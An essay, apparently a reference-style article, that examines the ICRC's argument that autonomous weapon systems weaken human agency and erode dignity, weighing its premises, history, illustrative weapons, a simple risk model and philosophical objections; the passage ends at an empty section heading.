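# Human agency and dignity when the link between a decision to use force and its consequences is too diffuse

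## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

In April 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflict, published *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a report on weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In one sentence of the report, the ICRC warned that if the connection between someone's decision to use force and its consequences is "too diffuse", "human agency in that decision is weakened and human dignity eroded". Human agency here means a person's capacity to act on their own intentions and reasons, and to do otherwise. Human dignity means the worth each person has as a person, which forbids treating them as a mere object.

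The report grew out of a meeting that the ICRC held in Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017. Fourteen outside experts took part, among them philosophers, roboticists, UN disarmament staff and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. The ICRC based the report on their discussion and some further research, but the participants did not necessarily share its conclusions. The sentence appears in a passage that mostly relays what other people argue, and the ICRC introduces it only as "the concern". The ICRC commits itself further in its conclusions, where it says that pointing to the humans who developed, deployed and activated a weapon is not enough, and that there must be a direct connection between a person's reasons for activating it in the circumstances and the consequences of the attack. The ICRC left open how close the connection must be and what form it must take.

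Most of the ICRC's work on weapons concerns international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict. Ethical arguments have a basis in that law through the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants keep the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Something is therefore not allowed merely because no treaty forbids it, though opinions differ on whether the clause is a binding test for new weapons or only an ethical guideline.

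### From activation to strike

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that finds and destroys radar transmitters, makes a simple case. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, listed it among the robotic weapons already in use; Christof Heyns was at that time the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area where it expects enemy radars. From then on a sensor picks up radio signals and software compares them with a target profile, the general description that triggers an attack when sensors match it. When a signal matches, the weapon attacks the source. Nobody approves the strike. Other weapons work from heat, shape, movement, weight or sound, but the sequence is the same. Davison, in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, explains that it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the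 strike, not the user". (Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, also prepared the 2018 report.)

So the crew knows what kind of target the Harpy will hit, in what area and over what period, but not which radar it will hit, at what moment, or who will be standing next to it. In the ICRC's example of an armoured vehicle, someone firing a remote-controlled weapon chooses a particular vehicle at a particular place and time, while someone activating an autonomous weapon system chooses whatever vehicles match a technical signature within a given area over the next minutes or hours.

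None of this requires artificial intelligence. A later ICRC paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), counts mines and certain missile defences as autonomous weapon systems because a sensor reading, rather than a person's choice of target, triggers the force. It excludes decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for a human who makes the formal decision, and weapons that only steer themselves. Heyns used "autonomous" more narrowly, for machines that can function in open and unpredictable surroundings, and said in 2013 that no military had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. Under the ICRC's broader definition, the argument is a criticism of weapons that armies have had for decades as well as a warning about future ones.

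The argument applies most strongly to anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people directly. Apart from landmines, armies have not mainly used weapons of this kind. According to the ICRC, militaries generally aim autonomous weapons at objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human operator watching who can intervene. In the same paper, the ICRC reports growing military interest in wider types of target and more offensive uses, which would move away from these practices.

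### The argument in four steps

The ICRC did not number its premises. Put in order, the reasoning runs:

1. A person exercises agency in a killing only if there is a close enough link between that person's decision and that killing.
2. Respect for the dignity of the person killed requires human agency in the killing.
3. Some weapons make the link too diffuse.
4. So killing people with those weapons weakens human agency and erodes human dignity.

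A human decision to use force is linked to the resulting harm by cause, foresight, intention and reasons. The link is diffuse when the decision determines little about who is harmed, where, when or why.

The important words in premise 1 are "that killing", which refer to the particular strike that follows the launch, perhaps an hour later, on a target that nobody picked out. The Harpy's crew plainly exercises agency in the launch, because it chose to launch, had reasons, and could have held back. A critic can accept everything the ICRC reports about how these weapons function and still reply that a decision to use force has never required any agency beyond that.

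Premise 3 combines a fact about weapons with a threshold that nobody has fixed. The ICRC notes that some people in the debate doubt that there is a clear point at which the decision passes from the human to the machine, and would rather agree on a minimum level of human control. The ICRC's sentence is also ambiguous, because "weakened" and "eroded" are words of degree, whereas "too diffuse" suggests a threshold. The argument supports a prohibition if there is a threshold, but if the problem is a matter of degree, it gives a reason against every loosening of the link, though other reasons might outweigh it. The ICRC seems to want both. It suggests that the concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether, but for weapons aimed at objects it mostly talks of limits.

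Premise 2 connects the agency of the person who decides to use force with the dignity of the person attacked, but a loss of one does not automatically produce a loss of the other. If a Harpy destroys an unattended radar station, the crew that launched it may have as little agency in the strike as the argument supposes, yet there is no victim whose dignity could suffer. Agency also does not guarantee respect, since a torturer acts with full intention and for reasons. Premise 2 can therefore make agency only a necessary condition for respecting the victim, not a sufficient one. The ICRC comes close to claiming that it is sufficient when it describes retained agency as "an acknowledgement of humanity" in the decision to use force.

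Without premise 2, the argument is only a complaint about the operator's position and implies nothing about what anyone owes the target. So the argument depends heavily on a premise for which the ICRC gives fairly thin support. That support is mainly the idea that it matters how a person dies, including how the decision was made, and not only that they die, together with a remark by Heyns that such weapons turn people into "zeros and ones". The ICRC applies the idea both to combatants who may lawfully be killed and to civilians endangered by an attack on a lawful target.

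The ICRC also raised a worry about responsibility. If nobody intended the particular attack, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody fairly can be. This worry is related to the argument but is not a step in it. A state could settle whom to punish by making the commander answerable for every death a weapon causes, but the link between the commander's decision and each death would be just as diffuse.

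### How the argument reached the ICRC

In September 2009 Peter Asaro, Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their mission statement included the demand that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did not take that position at the time. In 2011 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, acknowledged ethical questions but focused on whether anyone could program a weapon to follow humanitarian law. He granted that a robot might behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human soldier.

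The closest precursor to the 2018 sentence appeared in the ICRC's own journal. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) identified the basic issue as the "decoupling of human decision-making" from the start of lethal force, and argued for a duty not to delegate that decision to a machine. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic followed with *Losing Humanity*, which called for a pre-emptive ban. Harvard Law School's summary gives the danger to civilians as the reason for the ban, and adds that machines lack human qualities that restrain killing and that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable. By 2016, the ICRC records, Human Rights Watch was writing of a "threat to human dignity".

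Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* dates the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to April 2013. Heyns's report went to the UN Human Rights Council the next month. Heyns asked states to adopt national moratoria, partly because, he argued, robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. States debated the report on 30 May, the first time they had discussed the subject in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. By the time of the ICRC's report, more than thirty states had raised ethical concerns in the treaty talks that followed.

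The ICRC's version is milder than Asaro's in one respect. Asaro wanted an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, which would exclude autonomous weapon systems as a class. The ICRC asks for a sufficiently close connection and says explicitly that this need not exclude autonomy in weapons. This makes delegation a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. The ICRC has since taken a stricter position on autonomous weapons that target people. In May 2021 it called on states to rule them out, on both ethical and legal grounds. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in a joint statement reported by Al-Monitor (2026) that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", and that their fundamental concerns had not changed.

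### Objections to process and objections to results

The argument from agency and dignity is an objection to how the decision to kill comes about when autonomous weapon systems are used. It applies even when the weapon kills only people whom the law allows an attacker to kill. Other objections to these weapons are about results, such as that they will hit the wrong people, malfunction, or start fights that nobody intended, and better engineering could in principle answer them. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all.

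This is why the ICRC, in a short article on its report, says the concerns transcend technology and apply however crude or advanced the weapon is. The ICRC thinks it highly doubtful that anyone could write a target profile for "enemy combatant", since a fighter can stop being a lawful target within moments by surrendering or collapsing wounded. Even if someone succeeded, the ICRC would still object, because the weapon would attack whenever the profile matched, whereas a human in the same position might see a reason to hold fire.

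However, the argument is not completely independent of the state of engineering. Premise 3, unlike premise 2, depends on it, because the ICRC treats predictability and reliability as ways of connecting a person's intention to the outcome, and regards machine learning as a threat to both. A more predictable weapon lets its user foresee more of what will happen, and to that extent links the user more closely to the outcome. But on the ICRC's view, better engineering cannot make the user the one who chooses this particular target, because the user's instruction remains general however well the machine carries it out.

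Some evidence suggests that people care about process separately from results. In a 2011 survey that the ICRC cites, 81% of respondents rejected autonomous weapon systems and 53% rejected remote-controlled drones, but their reasons included distrust of the technology, so the gap proves little. A 2017 study by Ilse Verdiesen is more relevant because it compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was still among the main objections, and Dutch defence ministry staff were about as concerned as members of the American public. As the ICRC says, opinion polls are not the same as the public conscience of the Martens Clause, and they cannot show that the respondents are right.

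The opposing argument is that these weapons may harm fewer civilians. Heyns presented this argument, though he called for a pause. Robots do not kill from revenge, panic or fear. They can move closer and wait until someone fires on them before firing back, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. They might disarm or immobilise people instead of killing them, and they can record what they did. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classed as unlawful. If such weapons complied with the law better than soldiers do, commanders might have a duty to use them. Some human rights groups have argued similarly that armies with precision bombs should use them instead of less accurate ones.

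The ICRC replies that the claims lack supporting evidence and depend heavily on context, since an accurate missile does not protect someone targeted because of bad intelligence. That is fair, but it only disputes the facts. If evidence showed that autonomous weapon systems killed half as many civilians in some type of battle, a commander would have to choose between keeping human agency in each killing and saving more lives, and the people saved would have dignity too. The ICRC calls the loss of dignity a more universal concern than the risk to civilians because it does not vary with context, but it does not say how many additional deaths would be acceptable to avoid that loss. Someone could accept all four steps of the argument and still favour the weapons because they consider an affront to dignity a smaller loss than a death.

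## What makes the link diffuse?

The ICRC's argument works only if some weapons make the link between a decision and its consequences too diffuse. That is hard to judge as it stands, because the link has four parts that can loosen separately. Cause is the contribution the decision makes to the harm. Foresight is what the person deciding can know in advance about who will suffer the harm, where and when. Intention links the decision closely to the harm when the person aims at the particular target, and more loosely when they aim only at a type of target. Reasons link the two closely when the considerations behind the decision still apply to the harm that results.

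Suppose a commander orders the bombing of a bridge because enemy tanks are about to cross it, and the bomb falls a day after they have crossed. The commander caused, foresaw and intended the destruction of the bridge, but the reason for destroying it no longer applied when the bomb fell.

### Five ways a link can loosen

The ICRC puts most weight on the user giving a general instruction instead of choosing a specific target. *Target profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes of the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, describes this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner chooses a place and time because the target is there, whereas the user of a mine or missile-defence system chooses a kind of target, and sensors determine where and when force is applied.

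The target profile only approximates what the user wants to hit. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under anything heavier than 10 kg, which includes enemy soldiers but also civilians and animals. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg, but a bus weighs more than that. So a general instruction can weaken the link between the consequences and the user's reasons, as well as the user's intention. For example, someone who laid a mine to stop an infantry advance had no reason to kill the farmer who later stepped on it.

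How much a general instruction loosens the link depends on the target profile. Moyes mentions a weapon that recognises individual enemy ships by their sound. Someone who launches it against one ship has chosen the target about as definitely as someone who fires a missile at a building, but does not know where or when the weapon will find the ship.

Elapsed time mainly weakens foresight, because things change between the decision and the strike. It can also weaken the link to reasons, as with the bridge, but it doesn't affect intention. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrates this with two archers. An expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. A novice wants to hit the bullseye just as much but lacks the expert's skill and knowledge of the conditions, so shoots rashly and misses. Even the expert has less control over a longer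 flight, because more can happen to the arrow on the way.

Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its programmed path, and compares it to a Tomahawk cruise missile. Nobody controls the arrow in flight, but it does what the archer intended. Automation here brings the result closer to the intention, so handing a task to a machine does not always make the link more diffuse.

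A larger area of operation also makes the effects of force harder to foresee, because it contains more objects that might match the target profile and the user knows less about each of them. The surroundings matter as much as the size: a wide stretch of deep sea may be more predictable than a few city streets.

Unpredictable machine behaviour also makes the consequences of using a weapon harder to foresee. In bad cases the consequences are unintended too, because the weapon attacks something outside the category its user had in mind. The ICRC says that if a weapon went on learning after its makers had tested it, the link between intent and outcome "would effectively be severed". That is plausible for foresight but wrong for causation, since the launch would still have caused the strike. Learning before deployment is also a problem because, as Moyes points out, the objects that wrongly trigger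 a machine-learned profile may look nothing like the intended target to a human, so a commander cannot guess what they will be. Swarms are also unpredictable, because their members interact in ways that nobody programmed directly.

The link can be diffuse even when the weapon is predictable. A pressure mine's mechanism is about as predictable as a weapon can be, but the person who lays the mine doesn't know who will walk over it.

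Lastly, many people may each contribute part of the decision. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO chooses targets in a planned operation. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts find candidates and assemble intelligence on them, and reviewers test the intelligence and check that an attack would be lawful. A commander approves a prioritised list, and the people carrying out the attack confirm just beforehand that what they are about to attack is the approved target. The analyst knows why a building matters but not when the attack will happen, and the crew carrying it out may know little about the evidence.

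This divides both the causing of an attack and the reasons for it among many people, yet the alliance as a whole may be attacking one named building for a reason that several of its staff have checked. The institution's decision is then closely linked to the consequences, even though each individual's link to them is loose. The ICRC's phrase "the human decision to use force" implies a single decision and leaves unclear whose link matters.

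### Five weapons compared

| Weapon | The user chooses | The user leaves open | What loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle shot | Target, place, moment | Very little | Almost nothing |
| Cruise missile | Target, place, approximate time | Who else will be there on impact | Foresight |
| Ship's missile defence | Type of target, area around the ship, period of operation | Which missile, at what moment | Intention, and foresight slightly |
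| Loitering munition such as the Harpy | Type of target, search area, period | Which radar, where, when, who is nearby | Intention, foresight, sometimes reasons |
| Landmine | Place and trigger | Who or what, and when | Intention, foresight, reasons |

Cause does not appear in the last column because none of these weapons does much to weaken the causal link between the decision and the harm. In every row, the harm would not have happened without the decision.

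The cruise missile suggests that the problem is not distance or delay, which separate a person from the explosion but do not hand over the choice of what to attack. Such a missile may fly for an hour and land hundreds of kilometres away, but the ICRC explains in a footnote that it is not autonomous, because its users intend it to hit a specific target at a specific time. The ICRC's 2025 paper likewise leaves out weapons that only steer themselves to a target someone has already chosen.

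This is in some tension with the ICRC's wider language. In *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a website for military readers, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina writes that autonomous weapons widen the "temporal, geographic and cognitive space" between decisions to use force and their consequences. Cruise missiles also widen the first two. If the footnote is right, the link must be diffuse mainly because of the "cognitive" space, meaning what the person has and has not settled in their own mind before launch.

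Sari's comparison of two weapons that home in on radio emissions illustrates the same point. A crew can fire a radar-seeking missile at a radar it has already picked out, in which case the seeker only improves the missile's aim. It can also launch a Harpy, which searches an area for radars on a stored list and finds its own target. Both weapons might destroy the same radar. A weapon's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a person selects its target. Devitt groups loitering munitions with the Tomahawk because some of them fly to a target that a human has selected.

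How diffuse the link is does not depend only on whether the weapon is autonomous. A cruise missile might take an hour to reach an office in a busy city, while a ship's crew might switch on a missile-defence gun for thirty seconds in open ocean. Only the gun is autonomous, but the people who fired the cruise missile know far less about who will die. Devitt discusses a child who walks into a targeted building after launch. On the traditional view, Devitt says, the child's death is terrible but the attackers did not act immorally, because they did the best they could with what they knew.

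The ICRC could fairly reply that the attackers at least intended to hit that building, but that intention did not extend to the child. The ICRC's concern about dignity also covers civilians endangered by attacks on lawful targets, and lawful attackers do not intend those civilians' deaths, whatever weapon they use. For bystanders, the difference between a close and a diffuse link must therefore depend mostly on how well attackers can foresee the harm, and some autonomous weapons make harm easier to foresee than some ordinary weapons do.

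The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected ships from missiles since 1980, searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement. Some missile-defence systems react faster than any person could. The ICRC concedes that a supervisor may be able to switch off such a system only after a mistaken attack, in time to prevent another. Nobody picks out the individual missile that the gun shoots down, so intention is as general as it is with the Harpy. But the crew has the same reason to destroy every missile heading for the ship, so it hardly matters that nobody considered each one separately. A general instruction weakens the link between reasons and individual attacks only when the targets that match the profile differ in ways that ought to affect the decision, as people do far more than missiles.

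Landmines are an extreme case by almost every measure. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which the ICRC quotes, calls them "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Soldiers who lay them know where they are, and each one covers a tiny area. But an ordinary mine can't be switched off and stays active indefinitely, so it may explode after the war is over and the front line and the reasons for laying it are gone.

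### Ten minutes and two days

The ICRC contrasts a weapon that flies for ten minutes with one that loiters for two days, and says that the difference in uncertainty is significant. A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose that objects which wrongly match the profile, such as civilian trucks that resemble military ones, enter the search area at random, at an average rate of 0.1 an hour. The rate is invented. The chance that at least one arrives during *t* hours is then

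1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

The chance that at least one wrong object turns up is about 1.7% over ten minutes and about 99% over 48 hours, when the average number of such arrivals is 4.8. The weapon, the profile and the place are the same in both cases. A commander can reasonably expect no wrong objects if the weapon is active for ten minutes, but should expect several if it is active for two days.

Area affects the risk in the same way. If such objects are equally common everywhere, doubling the area doubles the rate, so ten minutes over 288 times the area carries the same risk as two days over the original one. Even when the rate is very low, the risk becomes high if the weapon stays active for long enough. At an average of one wrong arrival every thousand hours, the chance of at least one is under 5% over two days, but above 99.9% for a mine left in the ground for a year.

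The 99% is the chance that a wrong object appears, and the chance that the weapon hits one may be lower. A Harpy destroys itself with its first strike, so it hits a wrong object only if one appears before a real target. If real targets arrive at 0.3 an hour and wrong ones at 0.1, one first arrival in four is wrong. The chance of a wrongful strike is then about 1.6% in ten minutes and 25% in two days. With a weapon that can strike repeatedly, the chance can rise above 25%. The model also assumes that objects arrive independently, which is false if, for example, refugees travel in a convoy.

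These figures concern only foresight, which could mean knowing how often a weapon will go wrong or knowing whom it will harm. A commander who had measured the rates could predict the number of errors very accurately and still not know which truck the weapon would hit or who would be driving. Insurers can likewise predict how many houses will burn, but not which ones. Good testing could keep the link close even for long missions if statistical foresight is enough, but no amount of testing could do so if the link requires knowledge of the particular victim.

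### Measuring the human share

The examples so far involve no human choice after launch. Where an operator still has the last word, one can ask how much the operator adds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. Their model uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. They define the human's share of responsibility for an outcome *Z*, such as attacking or not attacking, as

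Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

The *Y* terms stand for everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains given all the *Y* terms, and since the model allows for no other source of noise, what remains must come from the human. The result ranges from 0, where the machine's part fully determines the outcome, to 1, where the outcome is independent of the machine. If the operator makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*), where *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the machine's classification of the target.

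Suppose a machine recommends attack in half of all cases, and the operator departs from its advice at random 5% of the time. The operator then also attacks in half of all cases, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the operator's share is about 0.29. If the operator departs from the advice only 1% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08.

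But the departures in this example are random, and the score would be useless as a measure of judgement. The operator with the higher score has not thought harder and may just press the wrong button more often. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who spent an hour on each case, checked independent evidence and found the machine right every time would score 0, the same as someone who approved everything without looking. Douer and Meyer say explicitly that they are measuring causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral responsibility.

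Their own results assume a rational operator who has some independent information. Such an operator relies on the machine when it is better at telling targets from non-targets. Once the machine's detection ability, by the standard measure, is more than double the human's, the human share drops below 20%, and beyond triple it is close to zero. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. The share goes up again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. With a machine three times as able as the human, a large disagreement raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. So a high score might reflect an operator's conscience or carelessness, and telling which requires looking at the reasons for the departures.

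The model provides little information about the weapons in the table. It doesn't include time, so ten minutes and two days count the same. For the period after launch, the crew of a Harpy and the soldier who laid a mine both score zero.

Douer and Meyer also describe an older measure that is more useful for decisions involving many people. It counts how many other choices would have to change before a given person's choice became decisive. If the number is *N*, that person's share is 1/(*N* + 1). When five officers vote unanimously for a strike and a majority is enough, two would have to switch before any of the others became decisive, so each has a share of 1/3. If each of the five has a veto, each is already decisive and has a share of 1. The NATO process that Sari describes looks more like a series of vetoes than a vote, because a target has to pass every stage. So a long chain of approval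 doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's causal part, although it may well leave each person with only a few of the reasons.

### How close is close enough?

The ICRC has not said how close the link must be, and a critic might think this defeats the argument. The critic could argue that if a ten-minute search is acceptable, one more minute can hardly make it unacceptable, and that repeating this step would also make a two-day search acceptable, or a mine that lasts for decades.

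This argument proves too much. It would also show that nobody ever becomes old, since one more day never turns a young person into an old one. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox and disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but people can be clearly young or clearly old without a sharp boundary between the two. The ICRC's claim needs only some clear cases. A rifle shot at a visible enemy is a good candidate for a close link, and a mine that kills a farmer ten years after the war is a good candidate for a diffuse one. Anyone who rejects the claim altogether has to say that even the mine's link is close enough.

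The law of war already manages with a vague threshold for verifying targets. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, but, as Sari shows, states disagree about how certain they have to be. Britain's manual rules out an attack when there is "substantial doubt", the test in Norway's is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and on the risk from misidentifying the target. Rule-makers can also choose a number without believing that it marks a moral boundary, as they do with speed limits. Moyes accepts that numerical limits on how often or how powerfully a weapon may strike are perhaps bound to be arbitrary.

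However, the comparison with verification creates a problem for the ICRC. If the required closeness of the link also varies with military advantage, a commander with enough to gain may use a weapon with a very loose link. This ordinary weighing of harms and benefits fits badly with the idea that killing someone through a diffuse link fails to respect their dignity, because people do not usually think that we owe a person less respect when there is more to gain from killing them.

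A more serious problem than vagueness is that diffuseness has no single scale. A mine has a known location and an unlimited lifetime, whereas a Harpy searches a wide area for a limited time. It is unclear which link is more diffuse, and defining "too" more precisely would not help. One would have to decide which parts of the link matter and how much. If a person must intend to hit the particular target, the Phalanx fails along with the Harpy, and only the absence of human targets can explain why the ICRC tolerates the Phalanx. If the reasons for activating the weapon must apply to each strike, the Phalanx usually passes and the abandoned mine fails, while the Harpy's case depends on what is next to the radar. If a person must foresee who will die, some cruise missile strikes fail too.

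## Does a diffuse link weaken the agency of the person who decides?

The crew of a Harpy clearly exercises agency in launching it, but the ICRC's argument depends on the claim that the crew exercises little or none in the strike that follows. Agency involves intentions, reasons and the ability to do otherwise, so critics variously argue that the user does not intend the particular attack, that the user has no reason that justifies it, and that nobody can still decide against it.

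### Intending a kind of target

The ICRC reports the view that the user of an autonomous weapon system "is not applying their intent to each specific attack", because the system receives only a general instruction. Some people conclude that a commander may hand over the task of killing but not the decision to kill, which would require a human intention each time.

The observation about intent is correct but incomplete. A commander can intend to destroy every enemy radar in a valley without intending to destroy the radar behind the church, because the commander may not know it exists. Philosophers call an intention *de dicto* if it is about whatever fits a description, and *de re* if it is about a particular thing. The user of an autonomous weapon system has only a *de dicto* intention.

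Commanders have always had general and conditional intentions. An officer who orders a platoon to hold a bridge intends that the platoon will shoot enemy soldiers if they try to cross. The intention is general because it covers anyone on the enemy's side, and conditional because nobody may come. The officer doesn't know whom the platoon will kill, or when, but it would still be strange to say that the officer had no agency in those deaths.

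The soldiers at the bridge intend to kill a particular person, and in other cases nobody does, but agency in a killing does not seem to require that intention. A poisoner who puts arsenic in a village well intends to kill whoever drinks from it, and no court would accept the defence that the poisoner had never intended to kill the particular villager who died. In a military example from Leveringhaus (2022), *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, and it may kill any of the soldiers there or none of them. Leveringhaus distinguishes the "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants, which a human makes when programming a weapon, from the "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. With an autonomous weapon system the machine makes the micro-choice, and with the mortar it is largely a matter of luck. If agency in a killing required an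 intention to kill that individual, it would also be missing from much ordinary artillery fire.

A general intention to destroy tanks doesn't cover a bus that matches the target profile, so the argument from intention succeeds in this case. But it succeeds equally against a gunner whose shell falls short and hits a bus, so it is more an argument about mistakes than about autonomous weapons.

### Explaining an attack and justifying it

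If someone asks why a weapon attacked particular soldiers, the answer is that they matched the target profile. The ICRC calls this a causal explanation, and thinks the weapon's user may be unable to justify the attack by explaining why it was right to attack those soldiers in the circumstances. It adds that people establish moral responsibility by giving reasons, and that hearing reasons helps people feel that others have treated them justly.

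But a commander can usually say more than that the target matched the weapon's target profile. Suppose a weapon destroys a truck on a mountain road. The commander can explain that enemy trucks on that road supply the guns shelling a town, that this is a reason to destroy any of them, and that this truck was one. The match doesn't itself justify the attack, because it is only evidence that the truck is of the relevant kind. The reason for choosing the profile can justify the attack, unless something about this particular truck cancels that reason.

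Someone who uses a weapon that attacks any truck matching a target profile may have a reason to attack trucks of that kind, but can't tell whether the reason holds for a particular truck. The driver could be on the way to surrender, or the truck could be full of prisoners. A soldier with binoculars might notice this, but the profile covers only what its designers thought of and the weapon's sensors can detect. This matters less for targets that are all alike, such as missiles heading for a ship.

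Human attackers do not always have better reasons. Leveringhaus points out that killing in war is mostly impersonal. Often the only answer to why a soldier died is that the soldier was a combatant, in the wrong place at the wrong time. If that answer is good enough from an artillery crew, it should be good enough from someone who used a profile that reliably picked out combatants. (Like the ICRC, Leveringhaus doubts that anyone could build such a profile.)

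Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer a different argument about reasons, which Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) summarises and attacks. They hold that an autonomous weapon system cannot act for the right reasons. In one of their examples, a racist joins an army to kill people of another race, but kills only lawful targets. The results are the same as if a soldier with better motives had killed them, but most people would think it wrong to send the racist. A machine also lacks good motives, although it has no racist ones.

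Michael Robillard replies that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument treats the weapon as making genuine decisions while denying that it is responsible for them, which he considers incoherent. If the weapon decides nothing, the reasons that count are those of the people who built and launched it, and these may be good. A bullet doesn't act for the right reasons either, and nobody objects to it on that ground. Oddly, the argument would also count against a mine that can tell soldiers from farmers but not against an ordinary mine, because only the first would seem to choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. Even if Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right that something is wrong with such killings, it is the machine that lacks a reason, which doesn't show that the user's agency is any weaker.

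### The choice not to shoot

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher who took part in the ICRC's 2017 meeting, argues that removing humans from the point where force is delivered leaves the user unable to revise a decision to kill. A soldier who has an enemy in their sights and may legally fire can still take pity and refuse, whereas an unsupervised weapon that has picked a target will attack it. The ICRC draws on an earlier version of this argument, from Leveringhaus's 2016 book, when it says that a human might see a reason to hold fire.

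In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky connect this with the structure of the law of war. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so they have some discretion to do less than it allows. George Orwell used that discretion in the Spanish Civil War. He had come to shoot Fascists, but he did not shoot a half-dressed man who ran along the enemy trench holding up his trousers, because he saw him as a "fellow-creature". This discretion would disappear if programmers told a weapon to attack every lawful target it found. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI has published the same argument, that the legal permission would become "a non-discretionary directive".

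Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on choice itself, even a choice made from "sheer whim". They deliberately don't base it on compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. They say that once an autonomous weapon system has replaced the soldier, the outcome is fixed in advance, and neither the person who deployed the weapon nor the person facing it can reasonably believe that things might go differently.

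This is hard to accept as it stands, because the outcome is not fixed in the sense of being known in advance. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* even defines autonomous weapons partly by the uncertainty about whom they will attack and why. And if all that mattered was that things might go differently, engineers could arrange it with a random number generator that spared one target in ten. The enemy would then have some hope of a reprieve, but the killing would involve no more human agency than before. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, although they add that the restraint would itself follow a script. Orwell's choice seems valuable because he saw something about the man and could act on it, which is as absent from a whim as it is from a random number.

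Many ordinary weapons leave little room for such a choice. Leveringhaus discusses the NATO pilots in the Kosovo war who dropped bombs from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, and replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, while an unsupervised weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. But the crew of a Harpy also pushed a button, and a pilot can't call back a falling bomb. The important difference is how much each can find out before their last chance to hold back. The pilot has the coordinates of a particular target and releases the bomb shortly before it lands. The Harpy's crew has to commit before anyone knows which radar the weapon will find. The loss of agency is therefore a matter of degree, and for some autonomous weapons used over short periods it will be small. Leveringhaus accepts part of this conclusion, and says that many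 established weapons may be more troubling than people commonly assume.

Some philosophers deny that agency requires alternatives. In a famous thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, a person decides to do something, unaware that someone would have forced the same decision on them if they had wavered. The person could not have done otherwise, but seems to have acted freely and to be responsible. Leveringhaus's argument can still hold, because it doesn't depend on what responsibility requires. The man holding up his trousers had good reason to be glad that Orwell could hold fire, whichever theory of free will is correct.

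Leveringhaus does not think the argument is decisive. Enemy combatants have no right to be spared, so using a weapon that rules out mercy breaks no obligation to them, and saving enough lives would justify it. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could override their objection. Mercy can also do harm. *Battlefield Mercy*, an article on soldiers who spare lawful targets, argues that they do more than they owe the enemy but may fail in other duties, including their duty to kill. A soldier whom Orwell spared, for example, might have shot one of Orwell's comrades the next day.

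Orwell made the choice not to shoot, not the officer who had posted him in the trench. The officer could not have spared the man, because the officer never saw him. If an automatic gun had stood there instead, the officer's position would have been much the same, and the agency lost would have been Orwell's. So Leveringhaus's argument gives good grounds for saying that such killings involve less human agency overall, but it doesn't yet show that the person who decides to use force has less of it.

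### What a subordinate adds to an order

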